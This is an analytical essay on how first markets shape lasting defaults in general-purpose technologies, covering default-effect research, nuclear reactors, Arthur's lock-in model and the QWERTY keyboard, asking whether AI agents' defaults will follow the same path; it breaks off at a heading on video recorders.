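# How Early-Adopter Markets Fix the Default Behaviour of General-Purpose Technologies, and Whether AI Agents Will Follow

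## General-purpose technologies, first markets and defaults

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet are the usual examples. Such a technology tends to sell first to a small group of customers who need it badly enough to pay for an immature version. Engineers, firms and rule-makers settle many details with those customers in mind, and some of these details later become the defaults for everyone.

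Card payments in the United States offer a small example of a default carried over from an earlier market. When shoppers ordered from a catalogue by post or telephone, the merchant never saw the card, and the card networks made the merchant, not the bank, bear the loss from fraudulent orders. The networks later applied the same rule to the internet, as a merchant-side consultant complains in Digital Transactions' *How Merchants Got Stuck With Card Fraud*. According to Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, American merchants still generally bear the loss unless the buyer passes an extra identity check called 3-D Secure, which is common in the European Union, Britain and Australia but much less common in the United States.

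### Who pays for a technology before everyone uses it

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau restate their three criteria. The technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering its users' costs, and make new products and processes easier to invent. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds that improvements in the technology and inventions in the industries around it reinforce each other. For example, faster chips make it worthwhile to write new software, which in turn justifies designing even faster chips.

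The first market, also called the early-adopter market, pays for the early rounds of that loop. It is the often small group of customers who sustain a technology before most people use it. They are not always the first users, since researchers and hobbyists often start sooner but bring in little money. They may also differ from later customers. The difference may be slight for a narrow product such as the dental drill, which dentists bought first and still buy. The later users of a general-purpose technology work in other trades and want other things, so an early choice is much more likely to suit them poorly.

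Network effects also reinforce early choices. A network effect occurs when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. When the next inventors start building, they find the first market's choices already in place.

### Defaults and standards

A default is what a technology does, or which rule applies, when nobody chooses otherwise. A standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. *Governance Characteristics of “Code”* (Shah and Kesan, 2002) treats the two as separate features of software. In email, a standard fixes how one company's server hands a message to another's, while a default determines whether a mail program displays the pictures in a message from a stranger. Anyone can change the picture setting in a few seconds without anyone else noticing, but a person who was alone in abandoning the standard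 message format could not write to anyone.

Economists call that situation lock-in. Each user would lose more than they gain by leaving an established option on their own, even if all would gain by moving together. The fraud rule is partly a default and partly a case of lock-in, because it applies unless the merchant arranges for the identity check, but no merchant can rewrite it alone.

Researchers have repeatedly measured people's tendency to leave personal settings alone, which is why those settings last. A shared rule or specification lasts because people would have to switch together, and the evidence for this comes mostly from economic models and history. Large effects in experiments on personal settings are therefore weak evidence of how firmly a shared rule will hold.

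### How strongly defaults hold

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known measurement of a default's effect in 2001. They studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically, leaving them free to opt out. Employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

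Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. The effects varied very widely. Forty-six of the datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no statistically significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults had a larger effect on consumer purchases than on other choices and a smaller effect on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment than about which product to buy.

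People leave default settings alone partly because switching takes effort, even if it only means reading a page and ticking a box. They may also take a default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knows what suits most people. And they tend to treat the preselected option as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, which most people weigh more heavily than a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

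Of the three reasons, effort had the least support in the pooled data. Two trained raters scored every study for how strongly its design involved each reason. Defaults had larger effects when they implied advice or felt like the existing state of affairs, but not when they took more effort to change. This is weak evidence against effort, because the experiments seldom varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary it. Chile once let people decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

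Software firms have long treated the default position as very valuable. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft in the late 1990s, government lawyers compared internet providers that distributed Microsoft's browser as the default with providers that did not. The browser's share rose from 20% to 90% in the first group and from 20% to 30% in the second, according to Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*. However, the providers chose whether to make the browser the default, so the default alone may not explain the gap.

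In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by assigning people at random. They recruited 2,354 desktop users, nearly all of whom searched mainly with Google. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then sent no further messages about it. Of the Google users who switched for the money, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

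The economists conclude that the cost of switching is negligible and that about a third of users pay no attention to the setting. They also find that Google's default position works largely by keeping people from ever trying Bing, so they never learn that it is better than they think. The usual list of reasons omits this effect. Such a default can last for years without users feeling held back by it.

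A default can survive partly through inertia and still serve its users well. Most of the participants preferred Google, some of them strongly, and Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would leave consumers worse off by $73 each per year.

Defaults appear to raise pension saving less over the long run than early results suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), some of whom produced early findings in this field, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as a reader of the pioneering studies might, gives a rise in saving worth 2.6% of income. Accounting for later choices, job changes and withdrawals reduces the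 estimate to 0.6%.

The effect of automatic enrolment shrank over time for several reasons. Employees who had not been automatically enrolled raised their own contributions and partly caught up. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% the third. Those who changed jobs early often forfeited part of their employer's contributions, and departing workers withdrew 42% of balances as cash. The default strongly affected initial saving but had a much weaker effect on long-term saving, so a study that stopped at twelve months would have overstated its lasting effect.

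Whether a default survives also depends partly on who would profit from its removal and whether they can remove it. The legal scholar Willis (2014) argues that a default allowing websites to track their visitors would stick too well, whereas a default forbidding it would prove too "slippery" to last. The websites that want the data also design the screens on which visitors decide.

### AI models and agents

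The AI model behind a chatbot gets most of its behaviour from training on very large amounts of text and other data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. It answers when a person types, then does nothing until the person types again. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps to complete a task. It may run a program, read the error message, edit a file and try again, with nobody typing in between. The model by itself only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that output into actions by giving the model tools, a memory and permissions. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well, so the choice of tasks and of what earns a high score directly affects how the model behaves.

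Agents have many defaults. They differ, for example, in whether they ask before deleting a file and whether they report a step they could not complete. Some of these defaults are settings in the harness that users can look up and change, while others are habits from training that users may not notice. Developers publish behaviour specifications that describe how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but a model's habits may not match them.

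### Four links and three tests

The first profitable uses of AI agents, especially writing software, could determine how agents behave for everyone else only if four conditions hold in turn.

1. A first market shapes a design. Paying customers want something particular, and the makers build it in.
2. The design spreads to people outside that market.
3. Later versions inherit it, because their makers build on what exists.
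4. Change becomes costly, so the design stays even where it fits badly.

An outcome reached this way is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Any of the links can break. Makers may drop what the first customers wanted once bigger customers appear, or sell the two groups different products. A new version may be designed from scratch. AI has its own routes of inheritance, including synthetic data (training text written by AI models instead of people) and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). But a developer can retrain a model within months, and each retraining is a chance to drop an inherited habit. Because all four links must hold, moderate confidence in each means low confidence in the whole. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 24% of the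 time.

Three tests help show whether a historical case supports this account. The origin test is whether the default met a need of the first market. There should be some evidence that the makers chose the default for early customers, such as a contract, a design document, a participant's recollection, or a feature that would have made little sense for anyone else. The mere presence of those customers when the default took shape is not enough. A default that fails this test may still be a good example of lock-in, but the first market did not cause it.

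The divergence test is whether later users needed something different from what early adopters needed. If they didn't, the default's survival is very weak evidence that the first market fixed it, since a default that suits everyone would probably have lasted wherever it began. This test is often the hardest to apply, because people who have known only one arrangement are poor judges of what they would have preferred. Google users who had never properly tried Bing are an example.

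A default passes the persistence test if it was still in place after those later users had arrived in large numbers and had a real opportunity to change it. The pension figures are a reason to insist on a long enough period, and to look at what people end up doing as well as the setting they were given.

Even a case that passes all three tests is subject to selection bias. Writers retell stories of early choices that lasted because they lasted, and rarely record features that a first market demanded and the next model lacked. Even if only one early default in fifty outlived its first market, the literature would still consist mostly of those that survived.

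Researchers who pool experiments can check for missing studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their results for the asymmetry that unpublished studies would cause. They estimated that eight studies were missing, and adding them made the average effect larger. The history of technology allows no comparable check, because there is no population of early defaults in which to spot the gaps. Historical cases can therefore show that a first market can fix a default, and by what steps, but not how often this happens. A partial remedy is to search each case for things the first market wanted that later users did not inherit, since those failures come from the same source as the well-known success. AI agents escape this selection bias because nobody yet knows which of their present defaults will last, but the histories offer no base rate for predicting how many will.

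## How a first market's needs get built into a design

A young technology has more faults than its makers can fix at once. They fix the ones that paying customers complain about, and they learn what matters by watching those customers use the product. They postpone features that nobody has asked for, and often never build them. After several rounds of this, the product does a few things very well and others badly or not at all. By then, factories, manuals and spare parts are set up for that design.

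Later buyers with different needs get a design's features, but also its omissions, the things its first buyers didn't need. Omissions are harder to trace because no contract or design document records them. In the 1970s, for example, disk drive makers sold mainly to companies that built mainframes. Those companies wanted capacity and hardly cared about size, since the computer filled a room anyway, so drives were too large for a desk even though nobody had decided they should be.

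Four accounts from management research describe parts of this process, and they disagree about what happens when the later buyers turn up.

### Customers who are ahead, and customers who are merely early

*Lead Users* (von Hippel, 1986) gives the most optimistic account. A lead user has a strong need now that most of the market will have months or years later, and stands to gain a good deal from meeting it. Von Hippel calls these users a "need-forecasting laboratory", since a manufacturer can learn from them what people will want. Lead users also often build their own solutions, which show the manufacturer roughly how to make the product.

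Ordinary users are much less help with an unfamiliar product. Von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) cites experiments in which people who had recently used an object in the familiar way found it harder to think of a new use for it. The divergence test has the same problem.

In *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, Urban and von Hippel tried lead user analysis on software for designing printed circuit boards. They found lead users, developed a product concept from their ideas and showed it to a sample of ordinary users, who strongly preferred it. Building the early customers' needs into the design did no harm in this case, because ordinary users came to share them.

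But a customer can be early because it is ahead of the others or because its needs are different. The American navy wanted nuclear reactors before the electricity companies did, but it wanted reactors that worked under the sea, which the electricity companies were never going to need. A supplier may struggle to tell the two kinds of customer apart, since both pay and complain. Von Hippel's remedy is to identify a trend first and then look for the users at its front, which works only as well as the forecast of the trend.

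### When a design hardens

William Abernathy and James Utterback proposed in 1978 that products pass through fluid, transitional and specific phases. Utterback describes these phases again in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the fluid phase, the product is crude, expensive and unreliable, but it does something that a niche of customers want badly enough to pay the high price. Makers change the design often, using general-purpose tools and skilled workers. Fresh insight into users' needs, which often comes from the users themselves, matters more at this stage than advanced technology.

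As sales grow, most makers adopt one version of the product, called the dominant design. Utterback's examples are the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and the standard diesel locomotive. Firms then compete on price and buy specialised machinery, and even a minor change to the product may require changes to the machinery and other parts. By then a change usually brings a small gain at a large cost, so most improvements are small.

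A dominant design begins to emerge in the transitional phase, when the product is already entering other parts of the market, so the design may well reflect a much wider group than the first niche. Features built for the niche's particular needs should last only if the design becomes fixed before other users arrive, or if nobody bothers to remove them. Utterback offers the scheme as a set of hypotheses drawn from incomplete historical data on manufacturing. Software has no production line to rebuild, so the cost argument applies to it only in part.

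A firm may go on designing for its old customers even while its design is still easy to change. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, attribute this to how firms allocate staff and money. They found that disk drive firms gave both to projects aimed at powerful customers, while projects that did not yet have customers languished. The leading firms could have built smaller, simpler drives, but their existing customers had no use for them. New firms sold such drives to the makers of small computers. The drives then improved faster than buyers' requirements rose, until they were good enough for the older markets too, and several of the leading firms lost their position.

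Other researchers have had trouble generalising from disk drives. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, scholars have published few quantitative tests of Christensen's theory, and those few don't confirm it. They suggest that such upheavals are rare and that most managers respond well to the threat. Christensen replied that the statistical measures were too blunt. The tests mainly address the claim that leading firms fail, which goes further than the claim about budgets. Still, if most managers do respond well to new markets, existing customers probably have less influence over budgets than the disk drive case implies.

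### What a new use does to an old technology

The accounts so far mostly describe a design changing within one line of business. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) looks at what happens when people take an existing technology into another line. He calls this "speciation", the term in evolutionary biology for one species splitting into two. The move may need almost no technical change, but buyers in the new line reward different qualities and may have more or less money to spend. Over time the technology can take a new form, which may then spread to other uses and even drive out the older technologies there.

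Levinthal's example is wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz, who showed in the 1880s that radio waves exist, only had to detect them across a laboratory. Ships needed to signal over long distances, so the builders of wireless telegraphs worked on range. Their transmitters made bursts of sparks, which were good enough for dots and dashes. Speech needs a continuous wave, so the engineers who developed wireless telephony had to build a different kind of transmitter and abandoned much of the telegraph equipment.

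So a new market may reshape a technology or inherit its existing design, depending largely on whether it can pay for a redesign. *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* (2002), which Levinthal wrote with Ron Adner, turns this into advice for managers, arguing that spectacular commercial success has come from moving an existing technology to a new use. Graphics chips, designed for video games and later adapted for AI, are a more recent example.

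The four accounts make different predictions about a feature that the first customers demanded and later ones dislike. Von Hippel's lead users would seldom demand such a feature. For Abernathy and Utterback, its survival depends on whether the design has become fixed. Christensen and Bower would expect established firms to keep the feature until a newcomer sells a product without it. On Levinthal's account, the feature should disappear where buyers in the new market prefer products without it and spend enough to fund the change.

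### Light-water reactors: from submarines to power stations

Nuclear reactors are the usual example of a first customer's choice that lasted after the reasons for it had gone. A reactor gets heat from splitting uranium atoms. Most designs need a moderator, which slows the released neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Their main rivals in the 1950s used either graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons than graphite or heavy water, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which has a larger share of the atoms that split readily.

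The navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine's hull, run for a long time without refuelling and keep working in a rolling ship. Water slows neutrons over a very short distance, which allows a small core. Cost mattered much less, and the United States already had enrichment plants from its bomb programme. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval programme, also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in the submarine *Seawolf*. Sodium burns on contact with water, and the reactor's steam system developed leaks. The navy replaced it with a pressurised-water reactor, a light-water reactor in which high pressure keeps the water from boiling.

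An electricity company wanted a plant that would produce cheap power for decades. The plant stayed in one place, so its reactor didn't have to fit inside a hull. The company cared a good deal about the price of fuel, and it also had reason to want hotter steam, which turns more of the heat into electricity. Pressurised-water stations convert about a third of their heat, while Britain's later gas-cooled stations, which use hotter steam, convert about 40%.

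The design reached power stations largely through the government, which wanted a civilian station quickly for Cold War prestige. The navy's reactor was the closest to ready. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear research, gave the job to Rickover's team, which adapted a reactor intended for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The local electricity company supplied the site and the generating plant, but the government paid for most of the reactor. Westinghouse, which had built the first submarine reactor, went on to sell the civilian version, and commercial firms scaled up the navy's design, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* recounts.

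The US government spent heavily on nuclear power. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission's research took about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors averaged around 40% of the commission's share. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited operators' liability for accidents. The Department of Energy calls the value of that protection highly uncertain, but cites an estimate that by 2005 it was worth at least as much as all the commission's spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972.

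Neither subsidy went to light water alone. The liability limit covered any type of reactor, and the commission also helped to pay for stations cooled by sodium and by organic liquids. The subsidies therefore explain why the United States had a nuclear industry better than they explain why it chose light water. Light water's particular advantages were that it had been developed for the navy and that, from 1963, manufacturers were willing to sell it at a loss. General Electric and Westinghouse offered about a dozen complete stations at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Electricity companies ordered dozens more before any of the fixed-price stations had produced power. American loans and enriched fuel also helped light-water designs in Europe.

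Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) made this history a standard case of lock-in. He argues that the light water reactor dominates the market largely because the navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, although it "is considered inferior to other technologies". Makers learned from each reactor how to build the next one more cheaply, so rival designs with fewer orders fell further behind.

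The claim that light water was inferior is the weak part of the case. Gas-cooled reactors did produce hotter steam, and Canada's heavy-water reactors ran well on unenriched uranium. But heavy water is expensive, and Britain's gas-cooled programme went badly. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, first produced power in 1983. A defender of gas cooling can answer that light water would also have gone badly with so few orders and so little practice. That may be right, and it makes the dispute hard to settle. If experience lowers costs, comparing the costs of a design built hundreds of times with those of one built a few times doesn't show which would have been better with equal effort. Light water's compactness may also have been useful on land, where a smaller reactor needs less steel and concrete.

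Light water passes the origin test, but the navy's requirements and contracts directly explain only the pressurised-water reactor. About a third of American power reactors are boiling-water reactors, another light-water type, in which the water boils in the core. General Electric developed this type for power stations, drawing on research at a government laboratory, and American submarines never used it. The first market can explain it only indirectly, through general experience with ordinary water and enriched fuel.

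The two groups of buyers clearly had different needs, but it is disputed whether they needed different reactors, so the case only partly passes the divergence test.

The pressurised-water reactor passes the persistence test more easily. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but pressurised water dominates later construction. Some countries had a real alternative. France dropped its own gas-cooled reactor for an American design in 1969, and Britain eventually built a pressurised-water station too. They may have been buying the better reactor, or the one with the most experience behind it.

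Governments did much to keep the light-water design in use. Di Nucci's *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* attributes the design's early success to the tight integration of industry and government. Because the state was the first customer and then paid much of the second customer's bill, this case is weaker evidence about ordinary markets, where later buyers spend their own money.

Gas-cooled reactors also had a military first customer. Britain built its earliest ones mainly to make plutonium for bombs, with electricity as a useful by-product. The design also spread to civilian power stations but then died out, so only one of the two designs shaped by military customers became the world's default.

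### When early needs carry over

Power stations adopted only part of the submarine reactor's design. American submarines came to use very highly enriched uranium, which lets them go for decades without refuelling. Power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, because it is far cheaper and they can stop to refuel. They also added large containment buildings, which would not fit in a submarine. They kept water as the coolant because replacing it would have meant a new core, new fuel and a new safety analysis. A first market's needs are therefore most likely to survive in features that are hard to replace, usually those that engineers settled first and designed the rest around.

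Design choices made for a first market are also likely to survive when later buyers can't see what they cost. In 1965, an electricity company knew that its reactor used water, but it couldn't tell how much that choice cost, because the manufacturers' fixed prices hid the figure and almost no comparable station had run for long. Without that figure, the company had little reason to pay to try anything else. Households paid in the end, but they saw only an electricity bill.

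Finally, a feature tends to stay when other products and rules depend on it. Light-water reactors came to have enrichment plants, fuel factories and navy-trained operators. Each new station made it more worthwhile to supply the others, much like a network effect. American regulators wrote many of their safety rules with light-water reactors in mind, so a company that wants to build a gas-cooled reactor has to work out with them which rules apply. It also has to pay for much of the testing that public money covered for light-water reactors.

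## How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

Each light-water reactor made the next one cheaper to build and easier to supply. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur used a small mathematical model to study what happens when every competing product in a market improves with use in this way. Most economists know the model from the paper's published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

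### Two products and two kinds of buyer

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time, take whichever product is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. R buyers naturally prefer A, and S buyers prefer B. What a buyer gets from a product is

payoff = own preference + (benefit per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters).

Suppose R buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, S buyers value A at 6 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for both. S buyers prefer B by 4, so they switch to A once it leads by more than 40 adopters. R buyers prefer A by only 2, so they switch to B once it leads by more than 20. Beyond either point, both kinds of buyer choose the leader, and every sale widens the gap.

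In Arthur's main version, the next buyer is equally likely to be an R or an S. The lead drifts up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses until it crosses one of the two thresholds, after which it only grows. With these numbers, B wins about two times in three because its threshold is nearer. The contest lasts about 860 purchases on average. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order of arrival, could not predict which product would win.

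A first market removes much of that uncertainty, because the people who need the technology most urgently buy first. Arthur mentions this case in a footnote, as a run of R buyers followed by an endless series of S buyers. In the main text he calls it the most common case in practice, where people adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time and the conditions then change.

If the first 50 buyers are all R, the next S buyer would get 11 from A and 10 from B, so they choose A. That purchase extends A's lead, so the S buyer after them also chooses A, and A wins even if the other 950 buyers are all S.

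A first market of 30 would not have been enough. The threshold also rises with the difference between the two groups. If S buyers preferred B by 8 instead of 4, A would need a lead of more than 80. A larger difference therefore makes an inherited default more harmful, but also harder to establish without a large first market or a strong network effect.

The benefit also has to keep growing as more people adopt a product. If adopters after the thirtieth added nothing, A would never be worth more than 9 to an S buyer, and the two products would share the market. Arthur's example of a shared market is cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine coexisted into the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton.

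### What the wrong winner costs, and two remedies

Once all 1,000 people have bought, a network that includes everyone is worth 100 to each of them. The total value depends on what each person has bought.

| Outcome | Total value |
|---|---:|
| Everyone uses A | 106,200 |
| Everyone uses B | 109,900 |
| The 50 R buyers use A and the 950 S buyers use B | 100,500 |
| The same split, with A and B fully compatible | 110,000 |

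A's victory lowers the total payoff by 3,700, or about 3.5%. The loss is modest because most of the payoff comes from being on the same network as everyone else, whichever network it is. Arthur counts only earlier adopters when calculating each adopter's payoff, which roughly halves the totals but leaves the difference at 3,700.

The third row of the table shows that the S buyers have not necessarily made a mistake. If the first 50 buyers keep A, S buyers get 105 each by all choosing B and 106 each by joining the R buyers on A. The gain of 3,700 is available only if the early buyers also switch to B, which is worthwhile if switching them costs less than 74 each. Once all 1,000 people own A, switching is worthwhile only if it costs less than 3.70 each.

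A subsidy can change the winner cheaply, but only early on. At a lead of 50, a payment of just over 1 persuades the next S buyer to choose B. That sale narrows the lead, so the following buyer needs slightly less. Ten payments totalling about 5.5 close the gap. At a lead of 500, the first payment must exceed 46, and closing the gap takes about 10,600 in all. Even the early subsidy would produce the lowest total in the table unless someone also persuaded the first 50 buyers to switch.

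Making the products compatible works better in this example. If adopters of either product count towards both, an S buyer who arrives after 50 R buyers gets 15 from B and 11 from A, and so chooses B. Everyone then has their preferred product and the full network. This calculation leaves out the cost of making the products compatible. A's owner would also have good reason to resist, since compatibility removes the advantage of being ahead.

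### The QWERTY dispute

Economists have argued about lock-in mostly through one example, the QWERTY keyboard layout. Christopher Latham Sholes began developing a typewriter with several partners in 1867, and Remington took over manufacturing it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only a little over 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters with other layouts, including one whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

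*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that touch typing turned this slight lead into a lasting one. Touch typing used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from its beginnings in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists learned the layout that most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a machine's layout was becoming cheap, so the main makers of rival machines adapted to the typists and began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

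David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that the educational researcher August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the navy, typists who switched to it gained enough speed to cover the cost of their retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They discuss a navy study of the two layouts in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who practised on QWERTY gained 28%. But the navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain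 by almost half. Dvorak, who was then a navy officer and stood to profit from his patent on the layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

In 1956, the federal government commissioned a more careful test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who kept practising on QWERTY.

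Strong's result contradicts David's evidence but not his mechanism, since expensive retraining would keep typists on a poor layout. It is also little help in deciding which layout a beginner should learn. Studies of hand and finger movements are more useful for that, and Reason reports that they find differences of only a few per cent. QWERTY may be slightly worse than the best alternative, but it is a weak example of a costly mistake.

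Today a typist can change a computer's keyboard layout without buying anything or asking anyone else to switch. Few do, which suggests that the standard layout now persists more because of habit and the small expected gain from switching than because of network effects.

Typing speed also has little bearing on whether a first market shaped the layout. *On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) traces much of the layout to telegraph operators, who typed out Morse messages as they heard them. The inventors' first customer, in 1868, was the head of a telegraph college in Chicago, who asked for numerals. In 1870, two men from a telegraph company promised to buy machines if the inventors made improvements, including rearranging the keys.

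In American Morse, operators could easily confuse Z with S followed by E, and sometimes had to hear the next letters before they knew which to type. Yasuoka and Yasuoka think this is why S was moved near both Z and E on the keyboard. They infer this from the layout and the code, and cite no request that gives this reason. By 1878 most customers were shorthand writers, and in 1882 Remington's new sales company moved M and swapped C with X to avoid older patents. Telegraph operators' needs probably shaped some of the layout, but not all of it.

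Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, revive the theory that Sholes arranged the letters to stop the machine from jamming. Each key swung up a metal bar, and neighbouring bars tended to catch on each other. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letters on neighbouring bars follow each other only 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Yasuoka and Yasuoka object that E and R, which often occur together, were very close in the ring of bars. By their own measurements, though, one bar separated them, so both findings can be right.

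The inventors' motives are harder to establish. Galbraith and Kay read about 600 of the inventors' letters and other documents and found only a few minor references to the keyboard. They attribute this scarcity to a trade secret, which is possible, but a lack of references is weak evidence of one. One of the references, in an 1872 letter by Sholes's partner James Densmore, is about uniformity: "it is better to have them all alike".

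QWERTY passes the persistence test and partly passes the origin test, but it is doubtful that it passes the divergence test. Office typists copying a letter didn't need a layout that helped with Morse code, but nobody has shown that placing S near Z harmed them.

The market was also less decentralised than David's account suggests. In 1893 five leading typewriter companies, including Remington, came under one holding company. All five adopted QWERTY, and Yasuoka and Yasuoka date its general acceptance to 1898. Their common ownership makes it hard to attribute QWERTY's dominance either to thousands of separate choices, as David does, or to open competition, as Liebowitz and Margolis do.

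### Three degrees of path dependence

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "path dependence" for outcomes with very different costs. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) divides these outcomes into three degrees.

In the first degree, early events determine the outcome, but nobody is worse off for it. The direction of clock hands is an example, since either direction would have worked equally well. The hands of a clock built for Florence cathedral in 1433 turned anticlockwise, a convention that clockmakers abandoned after about 1550.

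In the second degree, people come to regret the outcome, but they chose reasonably given what they knew, and switching would now cost more than it would gain. The case of the 50 R buyers would be an example if nobody could have foreseen the 950 S buyers and moving to B later cost more than 3,700 in total.

The third degree requires the market to settle on or stay with an inferior arrangement even though people know a better one is available and its benefits exceed the cost of reaching it. In the example, this would mean that everyone stayed on A even though moving the first 50 buyers would cost only 20 each and the S buyers could easily compensate them.

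Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, because it is the only kind in which the market fails to make a known and feasible improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, but argue that the third depends on very restrictive and implausible assumptions.

Their definition sets a high standard for government intervention, but a first market can fix a default even when that standard isn't met. In a second-degree case, later users may keep a poorly suited default for decades because replacing it costs too much. Light-water reactors may be such a case even if every electricity company chose sensibly. Early customers can therefore have a lasting effect on the default even in a market that worked efficiently.

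### Prices, expectations and later versions

To keep his model simple, Arthur left out firms that set prices, buyers who look ahead and products that change after sale. Liebowitz and Margolis rely heavily on pricing and foresight. They argue that if everyone would gain from a better product, an entrepreneur can profit by getting people to adopt it, for example by paying for their training.

The example partly supports them. If a firm owned B and knew that the S buyers were coming, it could offer the first R buyer a discount of just over 2, the next just over 1.9, and so on. Discounts totalling about 21 would put B 20 buyers ahead, which is little compared with the 3,700 at stake. But B has to exist by then, and its owner must be able to recover the money from later buyers. The owner of A can also offer discounts. The firm that expects the larger profit, or can borrow more easily, may win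 even if its product is worth less to users. Sponsors can also strengthen a leader, as the navy and the manufacturers did with light-water reactors.

Liebowitz and Margolis have a better case with the keyboard. Dvorak owned his layout and promoted it for decades, and the navy's figures, if correct, implied that an employer could earn 2,200% a year by retraining typists. It is hard to believe that every large office would refuse such a return. David points out that employers had little reason to pay for a skill that a typist could take to another job. Typists could have paid for the training themselves, but Galbraith and Kay note that early professional certificates often required only 30 or 40 words a minute, so extra speed did little to improve a typist's job prospects.

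Buyers who look ahead don't always choose the better product either. Suppose all 1,000 buyers must decide at the same time. To an S buyer who expects everyone else to choose A, A is worth 106 and B only about 10, but if the same buyer expects everyone else to choose B, B is worth 110. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, asks when past events determine the outcome in markets like this and when expectations do. Arthur adds that rational expectations can make lock-in worse, since buyers who expect the leader to win have another reason to choose it.

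Laboratory evidence suggests that an early lead can be reversed. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 and found none in which people kept using an inferior product. However, the participants had no years of training or expensive equipment to give up, so the result is better evidence about expectations than about the difficulty of switching.

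The model also assumes that A stays as it was when people bought it. A typewriter mostly stays the same, but a software company can change its product after the sale. Suppose the owner of A removes a feature that the first market wanted and S buyers dislike. This raises A's value to S buyers from 6 to 9 without making it worse for R buyers. S buyers now switch to A at a lead of just over 10 instead of 40, so A's position is more secure. But the loss from A winning falls from 3,700 to 850, because A no longer has most of what made it unsuitable for S buyers.

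## Video recorders: what pornography, football and rental shops decided

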